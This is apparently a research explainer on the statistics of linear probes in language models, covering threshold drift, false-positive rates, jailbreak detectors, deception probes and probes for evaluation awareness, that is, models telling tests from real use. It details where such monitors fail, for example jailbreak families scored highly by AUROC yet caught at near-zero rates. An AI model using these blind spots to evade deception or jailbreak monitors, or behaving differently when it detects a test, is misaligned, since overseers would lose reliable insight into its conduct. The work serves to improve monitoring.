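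*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on different kinds of truth and lying and tested each probe on the others' data. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosines explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The paper attributes the difference to the shape of the data. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but effectively varied in fewer than 100 dimensions, so most of the probes' weights had almost no effect on the scores.

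In a follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the test to 24 datasets. For each pair, they trained one probe on the first dataset and a reference probe on half of the second. They used that half to calculate the similarity between the probes, and the other half to measure the first probe's AUROC.

| Model and datasets | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², ordinary cosine |
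|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truth | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truth | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truth | 0.994 | 0.656 |

They also show mathematically why the relationship is nearly linear. With balanced classes and normally distributed scores, the old probe's AUROC on the new data is Φ(d/√2), as in the earlier example with two features. If the reference probe separates the new classes very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to d/√(4 + d²). Both curves flatten as d grows, so plotting one against the other gives an almost straight line.

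| Separation d | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.004 |

The result depends on several conditions. When Ying and colleagues used the covariance within each class instead of the total covariance, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83. It fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference-of-means probe, whose direction can be far from the best linear rule. In simulations, R² fell to 0.67 when the classes were poorly separated and to 0.84 when some were very unbalanced, but non-normal scores lowered it only a little. Using only the variance of each coordinate was not enough, and reduced R² to 0.002 on the general language tasks.

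The method also needs labelled examples of the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The high R² is also less surprising than it looks, because a reference probe that separates its training half almost perfectly produces scores that nearly match the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine then mostly measures how well the old probe predicts the labels on one half of the new data, which should predict its performance on the other half.

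The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore mainly useful for explaining when two directions are interchangeable, which depends on the data. In the earlier example, the probe that relied mostly on format had weights (1, 4), and the probe that used only the concept had weights (1, 0). Their ordinary cosine is 0.24 on any data, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.50 on data like the training set and −0.29 when the classes swap formats.

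## Why does a threshold stop working on new data?

A frozen probe keeps its weights and offset, but its scores can still shift when the texts change. The same threshold then flags a different share of the texts, even if the probe ranks them as accurately as before.

Suppose that the scores for honest answers and the scores for lies are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means are 0 and 3. The AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the honest answers and 75% of the lies. The table shows what happens if the scores change on new data and the threshold stays at 2.33.

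| Change in all scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| 1 higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| multiplied by 1.5 | 6.0% | 93% | 0.983 |

The AUROC stays the same because none of these changes reorders the scores. The second row looks like an improvement if one counts only the lies the probe catches.

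Scores can shift like this even when the model represents the concept in the same way. If every activation moves by the same vector Δ, every score moves by w·Δ. If all the training texts share one style or system prompt, Δ doesn't vary among them, so the training data don't push the fit toward a small w·Δ. In practice, some texts move further than others, so the ranking usually gets worse too.

A shift in scores on new data barely shows up in the AUROC when old and new data are pooled. If half of the honest answers and half of the lies are new and score 1 higher, the AUROC over all of them is still 0.971.

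### One medical question in four styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) changed the style of a text while keeping its content fixed. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. They trained logistic regressions on the textbook versions of 400 questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, then tested them on the other 100 questions in all four styles. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. The best cutoff is the probability threshold that gives the highest accuracy when answers above it are classified as right.

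| Style | AUROC | Best cutoff | Accuracy at best cutoff | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Patient's question | 0.730 | 0.97 | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 65.0% | 59.5% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 68.0% | 63.0% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style preserves the ranking but not the score scale. The claim about ranking is a little generous, since the AUROC fell by about 0.10 on average across the four models they tested. The claim about scale rests on the cutoffs, which look dramatically different at 0.04 and 0.97 and convert back to scores of −3.2 and 3.5.

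But the cutoffs probably exaggerate the effect of style. The researchers chose each one on the same 200 answers they used to measure accuracy, and moving from 0.5 to the best cutoff raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. When accuracy changes so little with the cutoff, a few answers can shift the best cutoff a lot. They also picked the best layer separately for each style, so two rows may describe different probes, whose scales need not match. A cleaner test would use the same layer throughout and apply the cutoff chosen for the textbook style to the other styles.

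The probabilities were unreliable even without a change of style. For Llama-3-8B, they differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 0.20 on textbook questions and by 0.27 to 0.33 on the others. The probe was probably overconfident because it had only 800 training answers and 4,096 numbers per activation.

### Curated prompts and real users

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by reporting false-positive rates. The study tested several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One detector was a logistic regression trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real user messages, ToxicChat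 and WildChat.

| Model | False positives, ToxicChat | False positives, WildChat | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The probe flagged two and a half to five times as many harmless prompts as intended. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the false positive rate above about 9%. If the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread in every collection, the real messages scored on average 0.5 to 1 standard deviation higher than the Dolly prompts.

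Part of the reason is that 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training prompts also came from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different, but the probe had learned to give prompts of that kind low scores. This can't be the whole explanation, because a baseline with no training prompts had the same problem. The baseline flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was 12% to 17%.

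Some of the supposedly harmless messages may also have been jailbreaks, but removing WildChat messages with explicit signs of one hardly changed the rates. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

Setting the threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% or below. It also reduced the share of jailbreaks caught (last column), which fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2. Much of the earlier success therefore came from a threshold that flagged prompts too readily.

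### A high AUROC with nothing above the threshold

The averages in the last two columns cover twelve families of jailbreaks, and at the stricter threshold the probes catch almost none of the prompts in some families. The probe on Llama-2 caught 0.2% of the SAA family, although its AUROC for that family was 0.882. In the published data, the SAA prompts all contain the same harmful request and differ mainly in a string of characters at the end, so their scores may be close together.

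In the extreme case, every prompt in a family has the same score. The AUROC is then the share of harmless prompts that score lower. With an AUROC of 0.882, 11.8% of harmless prompts score higher, so a threshold catches none of the family if its false-positive rate is below 11.8% and all of it if the rate is higher.

The results of another detector, MTK, fit this explanation well. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of harmless and malicious reference prompts instead of using a linear probe. Its AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942, which would put the jump at a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Tehabsim's group found that MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%, where it flagged eleven more of the 500 harmless prompts.

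### When positives become rarer

If lies become rarer but honest answers and lies keep their score distributions, the false-positive and true-positive rates at a fixed threshold stay the same, because each describes only one class. But a larger share of the flags will be false alarms. If π is the share of lies, the share of flags that are correct is

0.75π / (0.75π + 0.01(1 − π))

at the threshold of 2.33 from the first example. The threshold that gives the highest accuracy moves as well. In that example, it is 1.5 + ln((1 − π)/π)/3.

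| Share of lies | Flags that are correct | Most accurate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.7% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 43% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 3.8 |

Researchers often train and test probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their tests of probes for high-stakes conversations. A threshold that maximises accuracy on such data is far too low for monitoring when positive cases are rare.

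In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) used a probe to predict whether the video frames a model has seen so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. They trained it on 3,059 short windows from one collection of videos and applied it unchanged to 3,913 windows from another, where positives were rare. Its AUROC there was 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the new collection. But at the old threshold, it classified 99.3% of windows as containing the evidence, and its accuracy was 13.8%. With a threshold chosen on the new data, accuracy was 86.8%.

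These figures imply that the evidence was present in only 13% to 15% of the new windows. Rarity alone can't explain the failure. A probe that flags 99.3% of these windows flags at least 99% of those without the evidence, and a change in the mix of classes doesn't affect that false-positive rate. If only the mix had changed, the rate would have been 99% on the original data and the threshold would have been useless there too, so the scores themselves must have risen.

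Resetting only the threshold, using eight of the new videos, gave an accuracy of 86.5%. The collection averages 93 windows per video, so this probably took several hundred labelled windows, still far fewer than the training set. The result is little better than always predicting that the evidence is missing, which would be right about 86% of the time. Ben-Ami and colleagues acknowledge that even the best possible threshold beats that rule by at most 2.8 points. Eight videos were enough to stop the probe from classifying every window as positive, but accuracy doesn't show whether the new threshold detects much.

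### The Goldowsky-Dill threshold

A threshold can also be wrong from the start. Goldowsky-Dill et al. reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and could reproduce its reported performance only by following the released code where it appeared to differ from the method described in the original paper.

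The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens. To allow 1% false positives, the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages across the calibration set. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses, took the 99th percentile of their individual scores, and compared response averages with that threshold. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on response averages, the true-positive rate on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

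The corrected threshold caught fewer lies, so if nothing else changed, it must have been higher than the original. If the scores of the deceptive responses are roughly normal, it rose by about 1.1 of their standard deviations. This is surprising because with independent token scores, correcting the code would lower the threshold and catch more lies. Suppose that the token scores are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each response has 100 tokens. The 99th percentile of the token scores is then 2.33. The response averages have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so their 99th percentile is 0.23.

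Cooney and colleagues do not explain the direction. They write that one might not have expected the difference to matter much, and note that Goldowsky-Dill's group had found the choice of threshold very unstable. Small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly altered the share of deceptive responses the probe caught.

One possible explanation is that short responses scored higher, though this is an inference, not a finding of either group. For example, the calibration data might contain 980 responses of 100 tokens with token scores around 0, and 20 responses of 5 tokens with token scores around 3, again with a standard deviation of 1. The short responses supply only 0.1% of the tokens, so they hardly affect the 99th percentile of the pooled token scores, which is about 2.4. But they make up 2% of the responses, so the 99th percentile of the response averages is about 3.

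Responses of equal length could produce the same result if a few of them contained most of the high-scoring tokens. Suppose 2% of responses have 40% of their tokens at 10, and all other tokens score 0. Only 0.8% of all tokens then score 10, so the pooled 99th percentile is 0, but the 99th percentile of the response averages is 4. Plotting the calibration scores against response length would help distinguish the two explanations.

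Whatever the cause, a higher corrected threshold means the released one flagged more than 1% of the calibration responses. The reported 96% was therefore measured at a higher false-positive rate than the one stated. The correction does not change the probe's AUROCs.

### When low accuracy does not mean a bad threshold

Cooney's group also told a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that it knew the user's gender and had to deny it. They had set the threshold of the probe with Goldowsky-Dill's design to flag 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On the denials, the probe had an AUROC of 0.68 but a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance. On models the group had trained to lie, it had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

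A strict threshold can bring a weak probe's balanced accuracy close to chance even if the threshold transfers to new data. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.68 means that the class means are 0.66 standard deviations apart. A threshold with exactly 1% false positives then catches 4.8% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Even the best threshold would reach only 0.63. The false-positive rate on the new data would show whether the threshold had also failed to transfer.

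### How few examples determine a 1% threshold

Even if new data come from the same source as the calibration set, a threshold for 1% false positives is imprecise because it depends on few examples. With 1,000 honest calibration answers, the usual procedure places it at about the tenth-highest score. If a fixed threshold has a true false positive rate of 1%, the number of answers above it has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 3.1, which is about 31% of the expected ten. In general, the relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of calibration examples above the threshold.

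The table shows the range in which the true false-positive rate falls 95% of the time, and how that variation affects the true-positive rate in this section's first example.

| Honest calibration answers | Number above threshold | True false-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% | 32% to 89% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 66% to 81% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 72% to 77% |

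Setting the threshold to flag 5% of the 200 Dolly prompts also leaves ten above it, so its relative error was about the same. A monitor that may flag only 0.1% of honest answers needs 10,000 calibration answers to reach the same precision.

This makes it risky to rank two probes by their true-positive rates at 1% false positives. Suppose two probes are equally good, and researchers calibrate each on its own 1,000 honest answers and test each on its own 200 lies. The threshold and the sample of lies introduce separate errors of about 3.7 and 3.1 percentage points in each true-positive rate. The difference between the two rates then has a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so the probes will appear to differ by 10 points or more about one time in seven. Using the same examples for both probes reduces the error in the comparison, because an unusual sample then tends to affect both in the same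 direction.

Training a probe several times does not measure this error if every run uses the same test data. McKenzie and colleagues compute error bars from three training runs, so the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of test conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language model classifier detected 55% of high-stakes conversations, and their best probe detected 43%. The difference may well be real, since their largest test set has 2,984 conversations. Their smallest, MTS Dialog, has 86, half of them low-stakes. A threshold with no false positives among those 43 could still have a false positive rate of almost 7% on new conversations.

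### What to report instead

The most useful addition is the false-positive rate measured on harmless data that was not used to set the threshold, along with the number of examples and a confidence interval. For the Llama-2 jailbreak probe, the threshold was set for a 5% rate on 200 Dolly prompts, but it did not transfer to ToxicChat, where the rate was 19.8% (99 of 500 prompts, with a 95% interval of about 16.5% to 23.5%).

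A sample of 500 prompts is too small to compare thresholds reliably at a target rate of 1%. With thresholds set on real user prompts, the probes on Llama-3 and Llama-2 had realised rates of 0.4% (two prompts) and 1.2% (six prompts). The intervals, roughly 0.05% to 1.4% and 0.4% to 2.6%, overlap too much to tell which threshold is stricter.

Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring the false-positive rate on traffic like that in deployment and reporting the true-positive rate separately for each family of attacks, with AUROC as a supplement. Plotting the true-positive rate at false-positive rates from, say, 0.5% to 10% would show sudden jumps like the one for SAA, which a single point can miss. For a monitor, it helps to report the share of its flags that would be correct at a realistic rate of positives.

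The Goldowsky-Dill case suggests that papers should also state whether the percentile refers to tokens or responses, how the probe combines token scores, and how many calibration responses the final threshold flags. If the target is 1% and the threshold flags 5% of the calibration responses, readers can see the error without new data.

To compare two probes, researchers can resample the examples with replacement, reset both thresholds on the resampled calibration set, and recalculate the difference in true-positive rates on the resampled test set. Repeating this a few thousand times gives an interval for the difference that includes the uncertainty in the thresholds. Related examples should stay together, as when Mishra and colleagues resampled the right and wrong answers to each question as a pair. The interval is rough if only ten calibration examples are above the threshold. It also covers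 only chance variation within the existing data, so it would not have predicted the rise in false positives from Dolly to ToxicChat.

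## Do probe scores show real differences between models or conditions?

Comparing models by AUROC avoids the problems of mismatched scales and unstable thresholds, because rescaling a probe's scores or moving its threshold leaves the AUROC unchanged. But two models can still get different AUROCs even if they represent the concept equally well. An AUROC describes one direction applied to one set of texts, and researchers usually build a new direction for each model. That direction depends on the contrast prompts, the layer and the fitting method.

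Two studies used AUROC to measure whether larger models better distinguish tests from ordinary use, and their results conflict. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) built difference-of-means probes for 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grows with model size according to a power law. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied much the same method to 11 models. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered.

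Both studies tested a direction at every layer on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and kept the best layer. The direction's sign means little, because the researchers build the direction from answer tokens but apply it to the average over a whole prompt, so an AUROC of 0.3 is as good as one of 0.7. Below, a model's awareness score is the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. For example, an AUROC of 0.711 gives an awareness score of 0.211.

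### Thirty-six pairs of contrast prompts

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël measured how much the choice of contrast prompts matters. Noël paired each of six framings that announce an evaluation with each of six that describe ordinary use, put identical task text after every framing, and built a difference-of-means direction from each of the 36 pairs. Noël then tested how well each direction separated the 400 prompts used in the two earlier studies. Those prompts contain none of the framings, so a model's activations on them stayed the same and only the direction changed.

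The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. The table uses the same evaluation framing throughout, in which the model is told that human supervisors are watching a trial. The last column is the correlation between the awareness score and the logarithm of model size.

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
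| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests if they used the agent framing, but less aware if they used the private chat. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

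With only four models, a correlation can easily be large by chance. Noël therefore split the 400 test prompts into random halves twenty times and calculated each framing pair's slope against model size on each half. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after the standard correction for using half the data, so each pair's slope largely reproduces on other test prompts. Because the check resampled only prompts, it doesn't show that four other models of the same sizes would give the same slopes.

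The directions also varied. Two directions from the same framing pair but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of 0.375. Low cosines alone can be misleading, as the example with unequal standard deviations showed, but here the model rankings also changed.

The performance of deception probes also depends on their contrasting instruction pairs. With the same model and test data, Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.374 using the default pair and 0.697 using one about lying under pressure. The test data were questions from the honesty benchmark MASK whose answers the model knew.

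### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement, to divide the variance of the awareness scores among its sources. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing pair accounted for much more, meaning that a framing pair raises some models' scores relative to others. In the table above, for example, the smallest model has the highest score with the private chat and the lowest with the agent.

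The reliability of a comparison between models is

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/k + V_mt/n + V_r/(kn))

where k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks of test items. V_m is the variance between models after averaging over all possible framings and items. It is what the researcher wants to measure, so it also stands in the numerator. V_mp is the variance from framing pairs that favour some models over others. Averaging over k pairs divides it by k, because a pair that favours one model partly offsets a pair that favours another. V_mt is the corresponding variance for test items, which averaging over n blocks divides by n. V_r is the remaining variance, which is specific to each combination of model, framing pair and block, so averaging divides it by the number of combinations, kn. A framing pair that raises every model's score equally appears nowhere in the formula, because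 it doesn't affect the comparison.

R is 1 if the measured differences reflect only lasting differences between the models and 0 if they reflect none. In the usual design, with one framing pair and one sample of items, R was 0.018. Adding test items without limit raises it only to 0.021, because more items don't reduce V_mp, the variance in model differences across framing pairs. That limit implies that V_mp is about 46 times V_m, the variance from lasting differences between models, since 1/(1 + 46) is 0.021. Adding framing pairs without limit raises R to 0.541, and it can't go higher because the variance from the test items remains.

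With the measured variances and the same number of item blocks, no number of framing pairs would bring R to the conventional target of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would suffice, assuming that the models really differ as much as their published scores do. For the four Qwen models, those scores span 0.102, but the averages over all 36 framing pairs span only 0.023. The estimate therefore depends on the same differences that the experimental results put in doubt. For another model family, OLMo-2, ten pairs were enough based on the measured variances, without this assumption.

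The formula also treats the framing pairs as independent, although the 36 pairs are made from only twelve framings, so many pairs share a framing. When Noël accounted for this overlap, the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings. Nine is therefore better read as a lower limit for models like these than as a recommended number.

The 0.8% could mean that the method is bad, or that the four models are almost equally aware of tests. In the second case, even a perfect method would attribute almost none of the variance to the model, and the published differences between the models would mostly come from something else. Either way, a score from a single framing pair can't rank these models.

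Details that papers rarely report can also affect results. Noël wrote twelve versions of the measurement, all compatible with the published description, which differed in the layers searched, the tokens left out of the average, the truncation of long prompts and the newline characters. In an analysis that included these versions, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point, changing the newline characters reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect when they tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, the fixed text that marks who is speaking. The default template gave a much higher peak than the other two.

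### Why the best layer raises the chance level

If a direction carries no information about the label, its AUROC on 200 positive and 200 negative examples varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.029. At a single layer, the AUROC is typically about 0.02 away from 0.5. A researcher who tries many layers and keeps the one farthest from 0.5 will usually find a larger gap by chance. If the layers were independent, that gap would typically be 0.053 with ten layers and 0.066 with thirty.

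Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so trying thirty layers gives fewer than thirty independent chances of a high score. Noël estimates that the models in Chaudhary and colleagues' study had the equivalent of 4 to 45 independent layers. Larger models usually have more layers, so keeping only the best layer's score could make scores rise with model size even if nothing else changed.

This calculation assumes that an arbitrary direction is at chance on average, which is far from true on these 400 prompts. Format again varies with the label, because the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are real user requests. A classifier using only word counts separated held-out prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 when Noël shuffled the labels. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted a test prompt, while "write" and "message" predicted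 an ordinary one. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. A probe could therefore reach a high score by responding to wording. The comparison doesn't show that word counts beat probes, because only the word classifier was trained on labels from this dataset.

An arbitrary direction can pick up part of such a difference. Let δ be the vector between the two class means in a space with D coordinates, and let T be the sum of the coordinates' variances within a class. A random direction of length 1 has an average squared gap of |δ|²/D between the class means and an average variance of T/D. The D cancels, and the separation d in standard deviations is given roughly by

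d² ≈ |δ|²/T

This can be well above zero if the classes differ in many coordinates. Noël used the earlier formula, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), to predict an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction at a single layer, and observed 0.599. Keeping the best layer raises the AUROC further.

Noël used the published contrast set of 204 questions to find a fair chance level for Manek's probes. Each question appears twice, once with the answer that indicates a test and once with the answer that indicates ordinary use. The probe's direction is the average of the 204 differences in activations between the two versions. Noël multiplied each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging, and repeated this 200 times. This cancels, on average, whatever distinguishes the two kinds of answer, while keeping the questions, layers and test prompts the same.

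These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published awareness scores. The comparison covered four Qwen2.5 models, each with two ways of presenting the questions, because Manek's published code contains both and does not record which one produced the results. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. The content-free average was 0.148 with one presentation, about two standard deviations below the published score, and 0.206 with the other, almost equal to it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score of 0.190 was below the content-free average with both presentations. No model's published score exceeded the content-free average by two standard deviations with both presentations.

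This result makes the published scores weak evidence that the directions carry information about testing. They may still carry it, since an informative direction may not stand out when almost any direction separates the examples. The same caution applies to the best-layer AUROCs above 0.7 that Heidari and colleagues reported. They used different test and contrast prompts, so Noël's chance level does not apply, and judging their scores would require a new chance level.

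### Two published claims reconsidered

Across Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models, the correlation between awareness score and model size was +0.600. Keeping only each model's best layer inflates its score, so Noël subtracted the expected inflation, which was 30% of the score for the median model. The correlation fell only to +0.561. The expected inflation hardly grew with model size, so it can't explain the trend.

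The scaling claim therefore still holds after this correction, but Noël could not apply more demanding corrections. Randomly flipping the signs would have required running all 15 models again on the original contrast set, and nobody has tested whether other contrast prompts would give the same trend in these models. Two of the published score files also appear to have their layers and test items swapped. It is unresolved which arrangement is right, and the answer determines whether the relationship with model size is positive or negative. Noël contacted the researchers and takes no position on what they intended.

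Manek's main claim was about which layer has the strongest signal. The best layer was near the end in the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, at 96% and 97% of the depth, and near the beginning in those with 14 and 32 billion, at 2% and 3%. But when Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and up to 83% in one. Many layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data can change which one scores highest. The best layer's depth may really shift with model size, but the location of the single highest-scoring layer isn't enough to show that. Noël recommends reporting how often each layer scores highest across resamples.

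Manek's description of the method implies a further problem with the early peak at 14 billion parameters. This model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 means the first layer, and the probe reads that layer's input, which is still only embeddings. The probe's direction comes from the answer token, such as "A" or "B", whose embedding doesn't depend on the question. If the code matches the description, the direction can represent only the difference between two letters, which would make it another content-free direction with a high score (an AUROC of 0.754).

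Noël attributes the conflicting trends in the two studies to the choice of prompts, since both trends lie within the range of the 36 framing pairs. This shows that prompts could produce such a conflict, but it is less clear that they did, because both studies appear to use the same contrast set of 203 entries from Nguyen's project. The studies shared only the Gemma and Llama families, in different generations, so they tested no models in common. They may also have presented the prompts differently.

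Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because earlier work suggested that these models had seen benchmark data in training. They had noticed unusually strong scores in small Qwen models. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones with exactly half of the framing pairs. Contaminated training data therefore need not be the cause of the pattern, although the experiment doesn't rule it out.

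The main limit of Noël's analysis is that its variance estimates come from four models in one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Noël later repeated the experiment on two other families. The 36 framing pairs were also designed rather than sampled from what researchers write, and a more uniform set would produce less variation.

| Model family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Variance from the model |
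|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

Both positive and negative signs appeared in every family, and the interaction between model and framing pair always accounted for more variance than the model alone. But the size of the problem varied a lot. In OLMo-2, larger models scored higher on five of six framing pairs, which is at least weak evidence of a trend in that family.

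### Refitted and frozen probes

When comparing conditions within one model, researchers can refit the probe for each condition or fit it once and keep it frozen. Jayabahu shows that these two designs can give very different results. In the same game of allies and rivals, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, from a mild hint to an emphatic order, without changing the model's weights.

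For each version of the instruction, Jayabahu fitted a truth probe on ally trials and tested it on rival trials. These refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, fitted under one reference instruction and applied unchanged to the other fourteen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000.

With one instruction, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual validation could not have shown which one would fail. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals on about 80% of trials, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across twelve pairs of instructions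 with similar rates of lying, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 across the ten pairs where the difference could be calculated.

The activations changed as well as the probes. At the final layer, activations on rival trials differed from those under the reference instruction by an average of 36% of their length. A refitted probe's AUROC reflects both this change and the change in the probe's weights, so the AUROC alone can't show how much each contributed, whereas keeping the weights fixed rules out the weights as a cause.

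A frozen probe can fail even when the information is available in the model's activations. Jayabahu fitted a probe on both ally and rival trials in the game where the prompt states the secret bit, then applied it without refitting to the version where the model has to work out the bit. The frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24.

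Refitting a probe tests whether a newly trained linear rule can predict the label in this condition, while using a frozen probe tests whether an existing rule still works. Reporting both results narrows down the explanation for a difference.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What the scores indicate |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | The old direction still ranks the examples correctly |
| high | low | The label is still decodable, but the new fit follows something else |
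| low | high | The label is decodable along a different direction |
| low | low | Neither rule works, but another one might |

The instruction with scores of 0.986 and 0.080 belongs in the second row, and the game with an inferred bit belongs in the third. Jayabahu used only one instruction as the reference for the frozen probe, so it is unknown whether a probe frozen from another instruction would have been as stable.

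### Why a frozen probe can't simply move to another model

A frozen probe usually can't be used to compare different models, because its weights are meaningful only for the model it was trained on. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so w·h is not even defined for a probe from one and an activation from the other. Even if the sizes matched, training gives the coordinates no shared order or meaning. If one model stored truth in its first coordinate and format in its second, and another did the reverse, a probe with the weights (1, 0) would measure truth in the first model and format in the second. Models derived from the same base are an exception, and Tsatsos's frozen probes for unsafe requests worked well across them.

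For unrelated models, researchers can fit a translation between the two activation spaces. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran two models on the same neutral texts and used a regression to predict model A's activations from model B's,

h_A ≈ M·h_B + c

where M is a matrix and c is a vector. Inserting this into A's probe gives

w·h_A ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

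so Mᵀw serves as a weight vector for model B. The regression uses no labels for the concept. In tests with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own performance above chance. If a model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90, for example, the transferred one would have an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also reports that probes transferred through a learned map beat chance on most datasets without retraining.

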